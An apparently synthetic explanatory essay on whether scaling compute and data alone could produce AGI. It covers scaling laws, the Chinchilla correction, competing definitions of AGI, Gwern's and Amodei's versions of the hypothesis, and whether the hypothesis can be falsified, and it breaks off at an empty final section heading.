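# Whether scaling alone leads to AGI, and whether any credible expert believes it

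## Scaling, scaling laws and AGI: the basics

The scaling hypothesis holds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, will come from training neural networks with ever more computing power and data. It took its modern form around 2020, when researchers at OpenAI showed that language models' errors shrink predictably as the models grow. Developers have since scaled up training enormously. Researchers disagree about whether scaling will lead to AGI, and about whether any expert believes it will.

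### Training a language model

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them repeatedly until the function's output is close to the targets in the training data. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Its architecture, the plan for how the parameters connect, is the transformer, a 2017 design that most large language models still use in some form.

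Language models handle text as tokens, chunks about the size of a short word. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest phase of training, the model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Since that token is already in the text, nobody has to label anything, and developers can use text in bulk. Brown, Mann and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens from web pages, books and Wikipedia (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020).

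Pretraining produces a model that predicts text. Developers then often apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem with a checkable answer, and training rewards the successful attempts. At first, this phase used little computing compared with pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, took 100,000 hours of processor time, or 3.75 per cent of the computing used in pretraining. It also describes RL computing as having grown massively.

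Developers can also use more computation after training. A model that writes out intermediate working before it answers uses more computation per question, and often answers better. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review to which over 100 experts contributed, lists this "inference-time scaling" among the ways developers had recently improved their systems. In 2020, "more scale" nearly always meant a bigger pretraining run, but it can now also mean more RL or longer working when the model is used.

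### Counting compute

Compute, in this field, is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model. For pretraining there is a handy rule, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived as follows. When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the cost is 2 operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, another 4. That gives

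compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For GPT-3, the rule gives 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or about 3.15 × 10^23 operations. Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10^23, because the exact parameter count is slightly under 175 billion. The rule ignores the operations a transformer uses to relate tokens to one another, which Brown and colleagues estimate are typically less than a tenth of the total. A more careful count for six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters gave totals from 1 per cent below the rule's estimate to 10 per cent above it.

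Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks training compute, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In an undated summary, Epoch AI puts the largest training run then known, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 1,600 times as many as GPT-3 used.

### The scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as the model, its data or its compute grows. This error, called the loss, is measured on text the model has not seen. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss would be about 0.69 for a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half, and zero for a model that always gave it a probability of one.

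Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and found that the loss followed power laws. With N for parameters, D for training tokens and C for compute (well spent, and counted in units of 8.64 × 10^19 operations), the fits were:

- L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, when only model size is the bottleneck
- L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095, when only data are
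- L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050, when only compute is

Under a power law, multiplying the number of parameters by a given factor always reduces the loss by the same proportion. Doubling them cuts the loss by about 5%, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion. How the parameters were arranged hardly mattered, as changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss. The paper also notes that the trend has to flatten before the loss reaches zero.

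GPT-3 was in part a test of this. Its training extended the compute trend by another factor of 100, and Brown and colleagues saw at most a slight departure from the line. The formula for the GPT-3 family, as the writer Gwern quotes it in the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, has an exponent of 0.048. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss, or prediction error, by 10^-0.048, which is 0.895, a cut of about 10 per cent. A thousandfold increase cuts the loss by 28 per cent, and halving it by compute alone would require nearly two million times as much. The same formula can support enthusiasm about scaling, because the curve is dependable, or scepticism, because it is so flat.

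The early work also contained a costly piece of advice. Given ten times the compute, it recommended making the model 5.5 times larger but using only 1.8 times as much text. The field built very large models accordingly, and went on training most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to check, and concluded that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times for a tenfold budget. The earlier team had used one fixed training schedule for every model, which made runs on less data look worse than they needed to, and many of its models were very small. The corrected law is

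L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The first term is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on too little text. Enlarging the model reduces only the second. For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the second term is about 0.05 and the third is 0.25.

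Hoffmann and colleagues then trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher. It had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it penalties of 0.08 and 0.16, a lower total than Gopher's. Chinchilla beat Gopher on almost every task tested, scoring 67.6 per cent against 60.0 on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

The exact constants are less reliable than the general lesson. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the original data, disputes the original confidence intervals, one of which spanned only 0.454 to 0.455. The 2022 law implies about 20 tokens per parameter, but developers now often exceed that ratio deliberately because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly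 1,900 per parameter.

RL has no settled law of this kind. In RL, the model's own behaviour determines what it learns from next, whereas the text used in pretraining stays the same whatever the model does. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fits an S-shaped curve in which reward climbs and then levels off at a ceiling that depends on the training method. The early part of a run predicted the later part well. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found no single straight-line trend (on logarithmic axes) for the best use of compute in Craftax, a video game built for research, and argues against the existence of scaling laws for RL environments in general. Extrapolating from the 2020 curves to systems that depend heavily on RL therefore goes beyond what those curves measured.

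### Prediction error and ability

These formulas predict how well a model will guess the next token. Its ability in areas such as arithmetic, law or chemistry has to be measured separately. The two do tend to improve together, and Brown and colleagues found that lower loss went with gains across a broad range of language tasks. But the match is looser for particular abilities. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large and varied test collection and improved on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but it did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

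Some abilities also appear abruptly as models grow, which the literature has called emergence since *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that these abilities are hard to forecast because smaller models all perform about the same, leaving no trend to extrapolate. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a straight-line trend projected from pretraining loss in 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could alter the trend completely.

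The loss evidently tracks something real about what a model can do. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with equal prediction error have equal abilities, even if they differ in size or architecture, so long as the pretraining data stay fixed. But we can't predict from the loss alone which abilities a model will have. The formulas also don't show whether lowering the loss leads to general ability.

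### What counts as AGI

No value of the loss marks the arrival of AGI, and people define the term differently. Under one common economic definition, AGI is a system that can perform "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, traces this definition to OpenAI's charter and notes that it leaves open which tasks qualify and how much "most" is.

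A second definition is cognitive. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues require an AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They use a standard psychological model that divides human intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and perception. They adapt psychologists' tests for people and combine the results into a single score, with 100 per cent counting as AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. Results varied widely across abilities. The models did well on those that depend on knowledge, while *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies long-term memory storage as a prominent weakness.

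Others emphasize autonomy, the capacity to form complex goals and pursue them without a human specifying the method. "Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind framework, includes autonomy as one dimension, alongside how well a system performs and across how wide a range of tasks.

A system could do the accounts, write the software and draft the contracts as well as the staff of an ordinary firm, yet retain nothing between sessions except the notes it leaves in files and do nothing until somebody gives it a job. If such office work makes up most paid work, this system is AGI by the economic definition. It fails the cognitive definition, because a score of 100 per cent also requires human-level memory. With that memory it might pass the cognitive tests too, but it would still fall short for anyone who requires autonomy. Two people could therefore agree about everything the system did and still disagree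 about whether scaling had produced AGI.

### The dispute

Proponents of the scaling hypothesis say that, given a suitable architecture, larger networks and more training will be enough to reach AGI. *The Scaling Hypothesis* set out a strong form of this position in 2020. Many critics reply that it is false, and some add that nobody serious believes it. These are separate claims, since a well-qualified researcher may hold a view that turns out to be mistaken. Both also depend on what "scaling alone" excludes. The hypothesis is much easier to defend if scaling includes reinforcement learning and each year's routine engineering than if it means only building a larger GPT-3.

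## The scaling hypothesis in its proponents' own words

In the best-known statements of the scaling hypothesis, its proponents all call for something besides size. They disagree about what else is needed and how much of it researchers already had.

### Hardware and the bitter lesson

In the 1970s the roboticist Hans Moravec took the unorthodox view that AI was badly short of computing power. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked the necessary theory. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that McCarthy joked it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

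Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated how much computing power a human-level machine would need. The retina makes about a million edge and motion detections, ten times a second. A robot vision program of the time used about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 10^14 instructions a second. Moravec expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

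Moravec qualified this hardware-based forecast: "There are considerations other than sheer scale." Carefully hand-written programs worked best on slow machines, but machines a hundred times faster could run programs with more parameters than any programmer had time to adjust, and there the programs that learned from examples did better. Replying to commentators in Hanson and Moravec (1998), Moravec also wrote that human intuition needs "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" as well as speed.

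In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton argued more generally, from 70 years of AI research, that general methods using far more computation eventually overtake programs built on researchers' own understanding of a subject. Building in that understanding had helped for a while in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, but in each field the general methods later did better. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people play. Sutton wrote that two methods, search and learning, seem to keep improving however much computation they are given, and he advised researchers to build in only "meta-methods" that can discover the world's complexity for themselves.

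*The Bitter Lesson* compares two research strategies and identifies which one works better as computing gets cheaper. Sutton didn't say that this strategy would reach human-level intelligence, or that the learning methods of 2019 were good enough to get there. The essay doesn't mention language models. It supports only part of the scaling hypothesis, though people often cite it as a founding text.

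### Gwern's strong and weak hypotheses

Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* turned the lesson about strategy into a prediction about AGI. Its "strong scaling hypothesis" is that "once we find a scalable architecture", researchers "can simply train ever larger NNs" (neural networks), and more and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way for a network to do well on all its tasks and data. Gwern called an architecture scalable if, like the brain, it can use much the same structure for everything. The essay's two examples are self-attention, which transformers use to relate tokens to one another, and convolutions, which apply the same small filter all over an image.

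Broad data are a second requirement, because a bigger network without more varied data may simply memorise more. "Neural nets are lazy," Gwern writes, and will take a shortcut if the training allows one. A network that sees a few thousand sums can memorise them, but if it sees far more than it can store, learning a general procedure for addition becomes the easier way to predict the answers. Gwern cites a similar pattern in CoinRun, a video game built for research. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels one by one and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to handle unseen levels.

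Gwern was less particular about the architecture. He thought recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token after another, would probably have worked as well but been much more expensive. He saw the transformer's advantage as mostly efficiency.

Gwern also expected AGI to be more than a larger GPT-3. He called GPT-3's architecture obsolete and its training method the dumbest possible, and described GPT's part in AGI as "Not the whole picture, but a big part." He imagined that the next system would have a network 100 times the size, trained on 100 times the data, including video, photographs and robotics as well as text. This network would be the core of an agent that used reinforcement learning and planning on thousands of tasks at once, so even the "strong" hypothesis of 2020 had room for reinforcement learning. In 2025 Gwern added a note to the essay saying that AI had developed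 roughly as he described.

Gwern used the term "weak scaling hypothesis" for what he took to be DeepMind's view. In this view, reaching AGI requires researchers to find the right algorithms, more or less rebuilding a mammal's brain one module at a time. Each module will be very large and can scale once somebody has invented it. Compute matters partly because it helps researchers search for the algorithms. Gwern guessed that the work would take DeepMind another decade or two.

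Supporters of either version can agree that no special ingredient separates people from other animals, so a machine with a rat's general intelligence would only need to be made larger to match a person's. But the weak version holds that people have to design abilities such as long-term memory, exploration and planning, while the strong version holds that training produces them. Gwern, an outsider, attributed the weak version to DeepMind, and mainly to its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, so it shouldn't count as the company's own statement. He was unsure whether Shane Legg, a co-founder, shared it, and he thought OpenAI was betting on the strong version.

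Gwern came to the strong version late. When he first took an interest in AI, in 2004, its advocates' reasoning "smacked of numerology". They extrapolated hardware curves, as Moravec had, and trusted that the software would follow. At the time nobody had a general algorithm that would improve with more computing power alone. Just before GPT-3, Gwern still suspected that the scaling curves had begun to bend. They hadn't, and he wrote of the advocates, "I was wrong and they were right." His old objection was reasonable, though, because the forecasts of the 1990s lacked the scalable architecture that the strong hypothesis starts from.

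### Amodei's seven factors

Dario Amodei helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 as OpenAI's vice president of research, and now runs Anthropic. By his account, he wrote a memo in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" and showed it to only a few people. He still hadn't published it in 2023, so what outsiders know of it comes from his recollections. The most recent is from February 2026, when he restated the hypothesis to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Clever new techniques don't matter very much, Amodei said, and only a few things do. He thought the memo had listed seven:

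1. Raw compute.
2. The quantity of data.
3. The quality and breadth of the data. GPT-1, OpenAI's first model in the series, learned from a narrow collection of literary text, and getting better at that text did little for other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a much wider sample of the web, and there, Amodei says, generalisation began. Given a list of house sizes and prices, the model could continue the pattern, though not very well, without having seen that exact task before.
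4. The length of training.
5. An objective that can "scale to the moon". The objective is the quantity that training tries to improve. Predicting the next token is one such objective, and reaching a goal in RL is another. The reward can be objective, as in mathematics and coding, or can rest on people's judgements of the answers.
6. Normalisation, which keeps the numbers passing through the network from growing or shrinking out of control.
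7. Conditioning, which concerns whether the training procedure can make steady progress, without steps that are far too large for some parameters and far too small for others.

Amodei mentioned the last two together, as matters of numerical stability that let the compute flow smoothly. Failing to meet these engineering requirements can look like a limit to scaling. In 2024, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that models have sometimes seemed to level off because of numerical problems, then improved again once researchers fixed them (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*).

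The first four factors overlap, since a longer run on fresh text uses both more data and more compute. They also have to grow together. Amodei compared network size, training time and data to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, which stops when any one runs out. The Chinchilla experiments had shown much the same for model size and the amount of training text.

Amodei gave Patel a different version of the list in 2023, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. He named model size but not training time, and included "symmetries", meaning that the architecture has to suit the structure of the data. A convolutional network, for example, can recognise the same shape anywhere in an image. The recurrent networks called LSTMs can't look back over all of a long text, so the compute "doesn't flow". He had forgotten the seventh factor, and said there could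 be nine or five. The architecture condition is important, unlike the exact number of factors, because it gives Amodei's hypothesis nearly the same form as Gwern's: scale works once nothing in the design blocks it.

Amodei calls his hypothesis "basically the same" as Sutton's in *The Bitter Lesson*, but he goes further by naming two objectives that he thinks are sufficient. Sutton commits to neither in his essay, and he has become sceptical of language models, as Patel pointed out in the 2026 interview.

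Amodei put the idea more briefly in early 2025 at a Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, where he said that AI systems trained by "relatively simple algorithms" get better at all kinds of cognitive tasks with more computation and data. That improvement will continue doesn't imply that it will reach human level, which needs a separate argument. On that point, Amodei told Fridman he had a "strong instinct" that there is no ceiling below the level of humans. Later in the same answer, he added the condition that developers keep finding new methods of training and scaling the models. He also said that "nothing but inductive inference" supports the expectation that the next two years will resemble the last ten.

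### The claim that RL scales too

The scaling laws measured in 2020 were for pretraining. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that the same pattern now appears in RL. A model's score on mathematics contests, he said, rises log-linearly with the length of RL training, so each doubling of training adds about the same number of points. He added that other companies have published similar curves and that Anthropic sees the pattern across a wide variety of RL tasks.

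The evidence for this is thinner than for pretraining. Patel had just observed that no scaling law for RL was publicly known, and Amodei's reply rested partly on Anthropic's internal results. A log-linear trend in a test score also has to end, since scores can't exceed 100 per cent. In 2025, researchers fitted S-shaped curves to RL runs, with a ceiling that depends on the training method. Such curves can include a long log-linear stretch in the middle, but if the ceiling is low, more compute won't raise it.

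Amodei also expects RL to repeat the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Developers began with narrow tasks such as mathematics contests, moved on to code, and are now adding many others. He thinks that as the range widens, models will increasingly generalise to tasks outside it. Patel objected that companies were building training environments to teach models to use particular office programs, which seems odd for a system that can learn on the job. Amodei answered that Anthropic aims to train on enough variety for the model to generalise. It isn't trying to teach every skill this way, just as pretraining isn't meant to cover every possible sentence.

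Some proponents included RL in the hypothesis before it became a major part of training language models, which is some evidence that they did not add it because pretraining alone had fallen short. Gwern's 2020 essay included RL, and in 2023 Amodei told Patel that the choice between RL and next-word prediction fell under one of the memo's factors. He recalled wondering in 2020 whether a model of that period might gain more from a large amount of RL than from further growth. Only the few people who have read the 2017 memo can confirm whether it said the same.

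### Whether any result could refute it

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue that a "weak" form of the hypothesis is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it, but that a "strong" form is not. The weak form holds that a model's prediction error falls as a power law of compute. The strong form holds that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls. Gwern uses the same two labels for a different distinction.

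The weak hypothesis is easy to test by training larger models and seeing whether the error stays on the curve or flattens out. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin put the exponent between 0.1 and 0.35, but that range is too narrow because it excludes the 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for compute. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the weak hypothesis uninteresting. Few people would care whether the curve held if lower error had no connection with what models can do.

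They object to the word "unexpectedly" in the strong hypothesis. Under the definition they adopt, an emergent ability has to appear sharply and unpredictably as models grow. If a new model lacks some ability, a proponent can reply that the next one will have it. Since nobody said which abilities would appear or when, no single disappointment counts against the hypothesis. Cognitive scientists who talk about emergence are in a better position, because they start from abilities that people plainly have, such as language, and try to explain how simple units could produce them.

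Rushing and Gomez-Lavin add that the sharp jumps may come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a model is adding numbers whose sum has five digits, and its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent as it grows. If the digits are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3 to 33 to 77 per cent. Its score therefore jumps on a test that gives no marks for partly correct answers, even though the number of correct digits rises steadily. Amodei made a similar point to Patel in 2023, saying that the probability a model gives to the right sum may climb from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model answers correctly.

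This point weakens the case that the hypothesis is unfalsifiable. If abilities grow smoothly under a suitable measure, researchers can project them forward and be proved wrong. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers register their predictions before they train the larger model. Such projections will often be difficult in practice, because Lourie and colleagues found that task performance seldom followed a predictable trend.

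The tests themselves pose a harder problem. Among people, scores on different reasoning tests rise and fall together, which is some evidence that the tests measure a common ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin see no such evidence for language models, so they regard the IQ scores that commentators have assigned to the models as meaningless. They note that this doesn't show the models lack intelligence. But it does mean that a model may fail because the test is flawed, and that passing may prove little. This is less of a problem for an economic definition of AGI, because a system can be judged directly on whether it can do a job.

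Gwern and Amodei both admit that they can't predict which abilities larger models will gain, but neither makes this unpredictability part of the hypothesis. Gwern raised the question of what larger models would learn and answered "I don't know", adding that he knew of nobody who did. Amodei compared a model's error to average weather, which one can forecast, and a particular ability to the weather on a particular day, which is harder to forecast. A prediction that AI trained in a certain way will match people can be proved wrong even if nobody knows the order in which abilities will arrive. But it has to state an amount of training, or its supporters can always say that more is needed.

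In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern asked sceptics, "What specific task, what specific number, would convince you otherwise?" It is fair to ask him the same. He argues that a model which predicted text as well as people do would have to understand what the text is about, so a model that predicted that well and still couldn't reason would refute that argument. In a footnote, he assumed that GPT-3's prediction error was about twice a person's and calculated that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. The human figure was a guess, and he called the extrapolation irresponsible. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary used about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute, so on Gwern's figures nobody has come close to testing his argument by size alone.

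Evidence could arrive sooner. Gwern listed several ways in which scaling might have failed. Training might need more text than exists, the curves might be too flat for scaling to be practical, the architecture might level off at poor performance, or a network might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. The last result would be especially awkward for the strong hypothesis, because the error would keep falling as predicted without the abilities that matter appearing. Because the hypothesis is conditional on a scalable architecture, a supporter can always say that researchers haven't found one yet. But Gwern named self-attention as an example of such an architecture, so a failure of transformers would count against the hypothesis as he applied it.

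In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern also made shorter-term forecasts, covering the next two years of AI, and later added notes on how they had fared. He calls one prediction his most important mistake: that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. That mistake was about companies and has little bearing on scaling. A more relevant prediction was that the largest vision models would come to resist adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool them, without further research on the problem. In a 2025 note, he called this "not yet proven" and said that researchers had abandoned the line of work.

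Amodei's version is harder to test, because a failure could be blamed on any of its factors. In 2023 Patel asked Amodei what he would conclude if scaling stalled short of human level. Amodei first separated practical causes, such as running out of data or money for compute, from a fault in the theory. If a much bigger model were no better and every architecture had failed, he would blame next-word prediction, because the rare tokens that matter most for a skill such as programming might be lost among the many that don't. He would then turn to some form of RL. This result would therefore refute the idea that a larger GPT is enough, but not Amodei's seven-factor version.

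By 2026 developers had made that turn, which left proponents fewer ways to defend the hypothesis. It would be in doubt if RL training on more and more kinds of task didn't improve performance on tasks outside the training. Amodei said he is least sure about work whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He told Patel that models already carry over a good deal from checkable tasks to these. If he is wrong, he said, models will master everything checkable, but only part of that ability will carry over.

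New inventions make it harder to tell whether the scaling hypothesis has been refuted. When Patel suggested in 2023 that the memo underrated the transformer, Amodei replied that the memo more or less covered it, because the transformer removed a blockage in older designs. One could say the same of almost any successful invention afterwards. But Amodei also made a prediction. He said another advance on the scale of the transformer was possible, but would probably speed progress up only a little because it was already so fast. A long stall that ended only when somebody invented a new architecture would count against that prediction.

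## What "scaling alone" could mean

Gwern and Amodei both allow for more than size. What "scaling alone" means depends on how much else a person allows, and there are four main versions:

- The literal version claims that the same architecture, training objective and kind of data, only larger, will reach AGI. It permits nothing besides size.
- The recipe version claims that scale decides the matter once researchers have a scalable architecture, broad data and a suitable objective. It permits RL, and other choices that let more compute do its work.
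- The incremental version claims that scale plus the routine improvements the field makes each year will reach AGI. It permits a steady supply of new ideas, but no new paradigm.
- The breakthrough version claims that scale is necessary, but so are one or more discoveries on the order of the transformer.

Rejection is the view that scaling today's language models is not the route to AGI. People who hold this view would start from something other than a language model, whereas those who hold the breakthrough version would add the missing discovery to large-scale training.

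Each version also needs a date, because its meaning changes as training methods change. In 2020, "the same, only larger" meant a bigger GPT-3. In 2026, it means enlarging a model whose training already includes human feedback and reinforcement learning, so the literal version now includes much that only the recipe version allowed in 2020.

The line between a routine improvement and a breakthrough is the vaguest. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI progress, quoted by the blogger Scott Alexander in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), separated steady refinement of architectures and learning algorithms from a breakthrough that makes an impossibly expensive model feasible to train. The size of a gain doesn't determine which kind it is, because refinements compound. Cotra assumed they would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Alexander cites a later estimate from Epoch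 AI of 3 times. Over five years, the first rate produces a roughly fourfold gain and the second a 243-fold gain.

### Continuation and sufficiency

The continuation claim is that more scale will keep improving models, while the sufficiency claim is that more scale will be enough for AGI. Sarma and colleagues describe these as questions of whether the current trajectory continues and whether it is pointed at the right destination.

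They then sort opinion into two camps, "continuation and sufficiency" and "plateau and insufficiency". That leaves no obvious place for the coherent view that AI will improve steadily without ever reaching AGI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start Safe Superintelligence, came close to this view when he spoke to Patel in November 2025. He said that AI with 100 times the scale "would be different, for sure", but he didn't think everything would be transformed.

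Sarma and colleagues report that both camps expect benchmark scores to rise, so rising scores can't settle the argument. The researchers would instead test whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning and long chains of steps.

The sufficiency camp they describe is also fairly moderate. It expects "incremental architectural improvements along the way" and counts tools, document retrieval and written-out reasoning as part of scaling current architectures properly. That camp holds the incremental version of the claim, and none of their camps holds the literal version.

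### Hard cases

The table shows whether each version of the claim would still be true if AGI turned out to need a particular change in method. It covers seven changes, and the starting point is 2016 for the transformer and 2020 for the other six.

| If AGI needs this change | Literal | Recipe | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers in place of LSTMs | Fails | Survives | Fails |
| Hoffmann and colleagues' correction | Survives | Survives | Survives |
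| Mixture-of-experts models | Fails | Survives | Survives |
| Training on human feedback | Fails | Survives | Survives |
| RL for reasoning | Fails | Survives | Disputed |
| Tools and memory | Fails | Survives if training covers their use | Survives for tools, disputed for memory |
| Teams of agents | Disputed | Survives if training covers teamwork | Survives |

The table has no column for the breakthrough version because that version is compatible with all seven items. Its supporters can describe any of them as routine or as one of the discoveries they predicted.

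Someone who believed in scaling alone in 2016 would have been scaling LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced. The recipe version is consistent with that change only because it requires a scalable architecture. According to the incremental version, AGI will not need another breakthrough, and the transformer is the standard example of one.

The correction by Hoffmann and colleagues changed only the ratio of parameters to training text, so it is consistent with even the literal version of "scaling alone". Yet researchers who measure algorithmic progress count it as a new idea, because it produces a better model from the same compute. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can hold more parameters without using more compute per token. Strictly speaking, this is a new architecture, but it is still a transformer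 that learns to predict text, and few people would call it a new paradigm.

Training on human feedback and RL for reasoning both change the objective. With human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. With RL for reasoning, the model writes out its reasoning at length and training rewards correct results. Amodei's factors cover both kinds of reward.

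It is harder to say whether RL for reasoning was routine. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, credits it with probably the greatest single leap in AI performance of the last few years. In February 2026, Alexander called the 2024 arrival of models that work longer at the time of use a kink in the trend that fell short of a paradigm-busting insight. But three months later, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) listed it among the landmark discoveries that led to modern language models. If RL for reasoning was a breakthrough and AGI needs it, the 2020 incremental version of the claim is already false.

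Tools make a system more capable without making the model larger. Under the recipe version, learning to use a search engine or a calculator can count as one more task for RL, though people still have to build the tools. Whether memory fits the incremental version depends on the kind of memory. A model that keeps notes in files needs only ordinary engineering, but a model that permanently learns from each day's work without losing what it knew before might need a real discovery.

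A team of agents is many copies of a model working on one job. Its supporters could call this scaling alone in the literal sense, since the model is unchanged and only the compute grows. The objection is that somebody has to design the procedure that divides the work and combines the results.

Another awkward case is that scaled-up models might themselves discover the paradigm that AGI needs. Scale would then have led to AGI, but the AGI would not be a larger version of an earlier model. Sarma and colleagues note that some sceptics reject even this possibility, because they think current systems can't reliably make the necessary conceptual leaps.

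Sutskever sees the same difficulty with the word "scaling." He told Patel that the move from pretraining to RL was from one type of scaling to another. But he said that if researchers found an entirely different way of training models, one could ask, "Is this scaling or is it just using your resources?" He thought the answer was becoming ambiguous. Anyone making a claim about scaling alone therefore has to specify beforehand which changes would refute it.

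### Freezing the methods of 2020

If methods had stopped developing in 2020 and compute had then grown a millionfold, a training run like GPT-3's would take about 3 × 10^29 operations, some 600 times as many as the largest run in Epoch AI's summary. Under the scaling advice of 2020, the model would have nearly 5 quadrillion parameters, about 28,000 times as many as GPT-3, but would train on only about 10 trillion tokens of text, 34 times as many.

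The formula from Hoffmann and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the result, though the giant model is far outside the range they tested. GPT-3's avoidable prediction error, the part that more parameters and text can remove, is 0.31. The giant model's would be 0.10. Dividing the same compute equally between size and text would lower it to 0.04, but that advice dates from 2022.

Supporters of the literal version must either predict that a model like this will be AGI or name a bigger multiple. Gwern guessed that human-level text prediction would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, so a millionfold increase is a little under half of that.

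The recipe version could be true even if the giant text predictor fails. RL agents already existed in 2020, so researchers limited to that year's methods but given a million times the compute could train one on text, video and thousands of games together. Supporters of the recipe version predict that some approach like this will work with enough compute. The incremental version is a weaker claim, and its supporters can expect a superb text predictor that still lacks whatever later years of routine work would have added.

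Supporters of the breakthrough version and people who reject the scaling claim both expect the frozen methods to fall short. They disagree about what to do next, since supporters of the breakthrough version would keep the enormous network and look for the missing discovery.

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) posed a more generous form of the question. He imagined that computers became a trillion times faster in 2016, and asked whether researchers using only the ideas of that period would build transformative AI by the end of 2020. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He put the chance at 90 per cent, compared with the roughly 50 per cent he read off Cotra's forecast.

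One project he imagined would train a far larger GPT and organise calls to it into "bureaucracies", which would split a task into parts, complete each part and combine the results. The idea of using teams of agents therefore already existed in 2020. Another project would rerun evolution in a simulated world to find whatever ingredient researchers had missed. Cotra estimates that this would take 10^41 operations, a million times the compute budget, so the project would have to be a million times as efficient as evolution.

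That second project makes scale hard to separate from discovery, because with enough compute a blind search could in principle find the missing breakthrough. So Kokotajlo thought it obvious that some amount of compute would be enough, and proposed that people argue about whether 10^35 operations would be. The millionfold version of the experiment allows only about 3 × 10^29, and someone could reasonably think that 10^35 would be enough but not the smaller amount.

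### Separating scale from ideas

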